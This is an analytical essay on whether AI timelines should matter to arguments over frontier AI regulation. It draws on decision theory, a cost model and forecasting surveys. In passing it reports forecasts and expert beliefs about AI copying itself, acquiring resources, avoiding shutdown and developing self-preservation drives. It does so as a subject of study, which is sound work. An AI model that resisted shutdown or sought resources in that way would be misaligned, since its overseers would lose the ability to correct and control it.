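1. If powerful AI is near, do not regulate.
2. If powerful AI is far off, do not regulate.
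3. Powerful AI is either near or far off.
4. So do not regulate.

This is a valid and honest argument. The statistician Leonard Savage called its underlying idea the sure-thing principle: someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event happens can choose without knowing if it will. A driver can sensibly wear a seat belt on both short and long trips, but it would be strange for her to give the length of the trip as her reason.

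If both conditionals are true, evidence about AI's progress can't make the conclusion stronger or weaker. Neither GPT-5's poor reception nor a sudden leap in ability would affect the case against regulation. Citing a forecast therefore adds nothing to the argument, and opponents have to support lines 1 and 2 separately.

Line 3 is trivially true if "far off" just means "not near", but people defend line 1 by imagining AI two or three years away and line 2 by imagining it 30 years away. Marcus's range of eight to 15 years and Toby Ord's median of 2038 both fall between those dates. If powerful AI arrived in 2036, legislators would have several times as long as they need to pass a law like SB 53, and the law would not go unused for a generation. An opponent has to pick a dividing year, then defend line 1 for every date before it and line 2 for every date after.

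The sure-thing principle also fails if the choice affects the event. Suppose that a country loses 10 if powerful AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, because by then people have learned to control it. A rule costs 1 either way. Within each case the rule looks like a waste, but if it lowers the chance of an early arrival from 50% to 30%, the expected loss falls:

- Without the rule: 0.5 × 10 = 5
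- With the rule: 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4

The AI Futures Project reasoned somewhat like this in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world would be ready (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Opponents would reply that an American rule can't delay superintelligence if Chinese companies keep developing it. According to Lawfare, the group's answer is for both countries to be extremely open with each other about AI research. If they would not agree to that, the opponents' reply is strong.

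### What the two conditionals need

To argue from the race with China that governments should not regulate if AI is near, an opponent has to show that the rule would slow American developers by more than their lead without slowing their Chinese rivals. The opponent also has to show that winning is worth the added risk. This is doubtful if the winner cannot control what it has built, because it then matters less who gets there first.

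Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", which is a problem for his administration's own case because a country with a large lead can accept a small delay. If the lead is only a few months, a rule that delayed a developer by six months could erase it, but publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents should take far less time. Altman told the Security Council that he did not believe OpenAI was in a race that prevented it from slowing down.

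Sacks's figure of 1,200 state laws supports an argument about their combined burden, which is more plausible than the claim that any one of them would lose the race. But that argument favors a single national law at least as much as no law. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that the burden is so heavy in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, a December 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They note that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with different state rules, and that the AI companies are richer than most of them.

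An opponent who argues that governments should not regulate if powerful AI is far off has to show that only powerful AI is dangerous and that evidence of the danger will probably appear before the harm does. The cyberattacks of 2026 are evidence against the first claim.

Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years did not commit to either a short or a long timeline. If powerful AI was thirty years away, the freeze would have done little to hinder rules on catastrophic risk, since states could have started work on them in 2035. If it was five years away, the freeze would have prevented states from regulating it until well after it arrived. A proposal based on a long timeline could have included a clause ending the freeze early if AI advanced faster than expected. Schneier and Sanders think the motives were "conservative ideology, cash, and China", none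 of which depends on when powerful AI arrives. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the freeze.

### Four explanations for using both premises

An institution can contradict itself without any of its members doing so. Krishnan thought the idea of imminent AGI was harmful, while Trump likes the word "superintelligence", and they worked for the same administration. LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed at Meta. People who want different things from AI can form a coalition against the same bill, as happens in most political fights. If this explains the pattern, each person's own statements should be consistent over the years. Internal disagreement is a weaker excuse for the White House than for a trade association, because the White House has to defend one policy and can be expected to know what that policy is based on.

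Sacks is one person, so the coalition explanation doesn't cover him. The best defense of his statements is that he was using different thresholds. In August 2025 he rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff by a single model. In January 2026 he was worried about a race, and companies can compete for customers and military advantage without anyone building AGI. It is coherent to expect fast progress without a takeoff, and he had expressed both views in the same post.

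The two parts of the argument weaken each other. If the leading companies keep overtaking one another, a company that falls behind for a few months can catch up. A brief delay is fatal only if a competitor can pull ahead permanently, which is the scenario Sacks said had failed. He can still argue that hundreds of permanent laws would weaken American companies over many years. But that argument is about the total burden of regulation, so it leaves room for a few rules on catastrophic risk that add little to that burden. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it is much more important to argue about the speed of takeoff than the date of AGI.

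A simpler explanation for Vance's answer about a pause is that he was replying to a question, and people often argue from assumptions they don't share. Someone who thinks *AI 2027* is fiction can say that even if it were true, a pause would hand the technology to China. When speakers don't say "even if", one can check whether they use the premise without prompting and whether they plan around it. Meta and OpenAI do plan around it, spending enormous sums on the assumption that AI will soon be far more capable, so they are not just granting it for the sake of argument.

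The damaging explanation is that an opponent picks whichever premise suits the audience, telling investors that superintelligence is close and legislators that it is science fiction. The record here doesn't show anyone doing this. Altman talked about rapid progress to nearly everyone, and Sacks made both of his claims in public. Proof would require evidence that the same person gave different audiences incompatible dates for the same level of ability within a few months. Securities filings and sworn testimony would be good places to look, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading statements there. Internal emails disclosed in lawsuits would be even better.

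Even without consulting documents, one can test whether an opponent of a particular bill relies on a long timeline by asking which forecast would change their mind. Someone who does should be able to name a date, or at least a range. If they can't, they oppose the bill for some other reason, which may be an excellent one. The White House's reaction to Mythos suggests that some officials would name a capability instead of a year.

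### Supporters who argue both ways

Supporters of regulation also cite both near and distant AI. They call for urgent action when AI seems near and for using the extra time to regulate carefully when it seems far. Anthropic, which supports some regulation, told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). Before ChatGPT, the people Helen Toner described argued from longer timelines, saying that even 10 or 20 years might not be enough time to prepare.

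Some make both arguments together. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece from Bloomberg Government, argues that if AGI is hype, Congress should hold companies to account for claims that move markets. If OpenAI is close to AGI, the piece calls that "even more alarming", because a company that botches a product launch can't be trusted with it. The AI Futures Project has also kept asking developers for more transparency as its forecast dates moved earlier and later.

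The argument for regulating whether AI is near or far off is valid for the same reason as the argument against, and it makes the forecast just as irrelevant. Its supporters have to show that if AI is near, a law can take effect in time and do some good. The European Union's long lead time shows that this is a real obstacle. They also have to show that if AI is far off, rules written now will not be obsolete or impossible to repeal by the time it arrives. Savage's condition applies to them too, because a rule that drove development to a less careful country could bring about the outcome they fear. Narayanan, Kapoor and *AI 2027* avoided part of the problem by saying openly that their shared proposals make sense on any timeline.

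The cost of the rule largely determines whether either side can ignore the arrival date. The table uses the earlier illustrative model and its assumptions, including a four-year wait and a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| Cost of the rule now | Adopt it now if the median arrival is sooner than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 years away |
| 2 | 17 years away |
| 3 | 11 years away |
| 6 | 4 years away |

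With these numbers, a supporter of the cheapest rule can fairly say that the date hardly matters. An opponent of the most expensive rule can say the same, unless they expect powerful AI within about four years. The date does matter for the two rules in between, and supporters and opponents are both wrong to say otherwise. Someone who thinks powerful AI is 14 years away should accept the rule costing 2 and postpone the one costing 3.

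The model leaves out the race with China, but an opponent can add it by assuming that rules cost more when AI is near. If the median arrival date is seven years away, waiting becomes the better choice only if the race raises the cost of the rule from 3 to more than about 4.1.

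## Which beliefs separate supporters of regulation from opponents

People can share a forecast even if their argument doesn't need it. If most opponents of frontier regulation expected powerful AI in 2060 and most supporters expected it in 2030, timelines would still be a good guide to which side a person was on. The records of a few well-known people can't show whether that is so. Surveys and forecasting studies might, but they have to distinguish timelines from other beliefs and interests that could divide the two sides. Compared with supporters, opponents may:

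- expect powerful AI to arrive later
- expect slower change after it arrives
- think AI will be easier to control
- trust government less
- worry more about a few companies controlling AI, and less about wide access to it
- have more money at stake

### Two months of argument among forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the beliefs of 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute brought them together in April and May 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out.

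The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. They had to summarize each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

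The skeptics and the concerned group hardly changed each other's estimates of the risk. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, not because of the skeptics' arguments. By the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

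On some questions the two groups' median forecasts were close, and on others they were very far apart:

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
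| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century, which shows that someone can expect it within a lifetime and still put the risk of catastrophe near zero. Their timelines may still have differed, since one person who is 90% sure it will arrive by 2100 may expect it in 2035 and another in 2085.

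The skeptics' long timeline was mainly for what would happen after powerful AI was developed. They thought some important tasks would be hard to automate and still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind AI's mental abilities. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

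The thousand-year forecasts cover extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group's median forecast put a 35% chance on such an outcome before 2100 and very little after that. The skeptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the next century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. The medians don't add up exactly because they come from different people. A skeptic who expects the danger in 2500 has a good reason not to want a law in 2026, but that reason is very different from thinking that powerful AI is decades away.

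### Events that would change their minds

If the two groups had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, news about AI's abilities should have narrowed their disagreement. Few of the 2030 questions were expected to do this. The most promising was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if no such AI appeared.

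Progress in mathematics was expected to change views less. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's estimate was slightly lower if AI succeeded. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but based on these answers, that should have done little to change the skeptics' view.

The two groups also trusted different people. For the skeptics, one of the most informative questions was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. The concerned group wanted to know whether leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI act as people intend, would become less worried, but that question had no informational value for the median skeptic.

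The two groups' short-term forecasts differed most on whether, by 2030, government would require AI models to be tested before release. The concerned group thought this 80% likely and the skeptics 10%. Yet the median member of each group thought such a requirement would make no difference to the risk. Participants studied a broader question about AI regulation for longer. The concerned group put the risk at 18% if the regulation passed and 28% if it did not, and the skeptics put it at 0.10% and 0.14% respectively.

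Both groups estimated that the risk would be about a third lower with the broader regulation, but this was a drop of almost ten percentage points for the concerned group and 0.04 percentage points for the skeptics. In the model used earlier, the groups disagree more about π, the chance that the danger is real, than about whether rules work or when AI arrives. The comparison is rough because participants may have treated the passage of a law as a sign of how the world was going, as well as judging its effect.

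A low estimate of risk does not necessarily lead to opposition, either. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The study measured beliefs about risk, so it can't show how many other skeptics would have supported a particular law.

### What the expert panel adds

The institute's standing panel has since produced better evidence that the pace of AI matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

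So the same experts think catastrophe is five times as likely if AI advances rapidly. The groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of 32 on a similar question, the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people. The two surveys had different respondents and thresholds, but a difference in expected pace seems too small to explain most of the 32-fold gap.

The panel was much less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public only 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

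The panel that puts AGI around 2050 also sees a real chance of a disaster above California's financial threshold within five years, which weakens the case for citing its AGI dates as a reason to wait. But the forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and a law on frontier developers would not prevent all of these.

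Economists and other experts also disagree more about what powerful AI would do than about how soon it will come. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each. Most of the variation in the long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. The survey's policy questions were about jobs policies such as retraining, which about 72% of the economists favored.

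### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, designed to find out which beliefs people tend to hold together. (P(doom) is slang for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About two thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics, and fewer than 20 worked in industry. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

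Field found two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an agent that may escape control. People who agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. People with the second view expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves. Many experts held views from both clusters. For example, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were overstated.

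The survey does not directly test the timeline explanation, because its question about timelines was about when people *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it. People in the tool cluster wanted it sooner, which makes sense if they think it will be easy to control. The survey also found that 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and this belief correlated strongly with others. But that statement combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 could agree or disagree with it.

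Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from shutdown. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew about it, 15% agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

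These differences are suggestive, but knowing about instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The skeptics in the institute's study were still skeptical after two months of reading and arguing about the case for AI risk.

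### Surveys that measure both timing and policy

No published survey seems to report the correlation between when people expect powerful AI and whether they support frontier regulation. The closest evidence comes from surveys about other kinds of AI or other policies.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that can feel and perceive. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which such AI was 50% likely to exist, but 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate it immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. This gap shows that something besides timing affects views on regulation, though timing and policy views could still be linked within each group. Regulating such AI also raises questions that a law on cyberattacks does not.

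In an experiment with 2,440 American adults, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no forecast. The shorter timelines did not generally increase support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

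The experiment is weaker evidence against the timeline explanation than it looks. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines also did not meaningfully change when participants expected job losses. If participants didn't believe the forecast, their unchanged policy views are little evidence of what a real change of timeline would do.

An existing survey might supply the missing correlation. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers Americans' timelines and their views on policy in 2023, so researchers could compare each person's timeline with their policy views. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used 2023 data from the same project to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, but did not include expected timing as a predictor.

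### Trust, market power and money

Evidence is mixed on whether trust in government and political ideology affect support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries including the United States, China, India and Germany, found that people who perceived more risk from AI and knew more about it were more likely to support regulation. Trust in government and political ideology did not predict support. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes from earlier research that both matter.

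In the United States, party seems to matter little to whether people want more government action on AI in general. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* (2026) reports that two in three Americans think the government has done too little about AI, with almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans. A question about a specific regulator might produce a different result, because a person can want the government to do more and still distrust the agency that would do it.

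These surveys provide even less evidence about openness and market power. To test that explanation, researchers would have to ask whether people fear a few companies controlling AI more than they fear criminals having access to it. Fear of corporate control best fits Yann LeCun's opposition to SB 1047, but a general question about support for regulation would not capture it, because someone who wants strict antitrust enforcement and no limits on open models could answer yes or no.

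Field's results offer limited evidence on whether financial interest shapes these beliefs. On average, industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics that AGI was too far away to worry about, but slightly more that catastrophic risks were overstated. This would be expected if people who earn their living from AI think AGI is close but prefer not to see it as dangerous. However, industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than academics that safety work wastes time, which fits that explanation badly. There were so few industry respondents that all of these differences could be due to chance.

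Money could also affect legislation without changing anyone's beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public doesn't pay much attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome, and points to new political committees that support candidates inclined against regulating AI. If so, even a perfect survey of voters wouldn't explain why a bill passed or failed, and lobbying records and campaign donations would be more useful.

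### A survey that could separate the explanations

To find out *which* belief matters, a yearly survey of timelines and support for a fixed bill would have to measure the other beliefs too. Researchers could ask each person:

- in what year a precisely defined AI system is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist
- how long after that AI will far surpass people at nearly everything
- how likely its developers are to keep control of it
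- how far the person trusts the particular agency that would enforce the bill
- whether concentrated control or open access to powerful AI is more dangerous
- whether the person's income or investments depend on AI companies

Everyone would then judge the same three bills, such as a disclosure law, mandatory testing before release and a ban. If the earlier model is roughly right, the timeline should matter most for mandatory testing and least for the disclosure law and the ban. Asking only whether people support "AI regulation" would hide that difference.

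The institute's panel, which Murphy and colleagues put at 339 experts, is large enough for a first attempt. It would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.15 between expected dates and support for regulation. If they found none, expected dates would probably account for no more than about 2% of the variation in support among experts like these. Field's sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.26 or more. Researchers would have to survey legislators separately, and many legislators might refuse to state a position on a live bill.

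Correlations alone would not show which belief causes the other, because someone who dislikes regulation may find distant timelines more believable. Researchers could therefore ask each person to judge the bills again, with a randomly chosen half supposing that the AI system will arrive in 2060 and the rest supposing 2030. Answers to hypothetical questions are not very reliable by themselves. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates of the risk, but several lowered those estimates when governments began to pay attention. Researchers would still have to question the same people again after a real surprise in AI.
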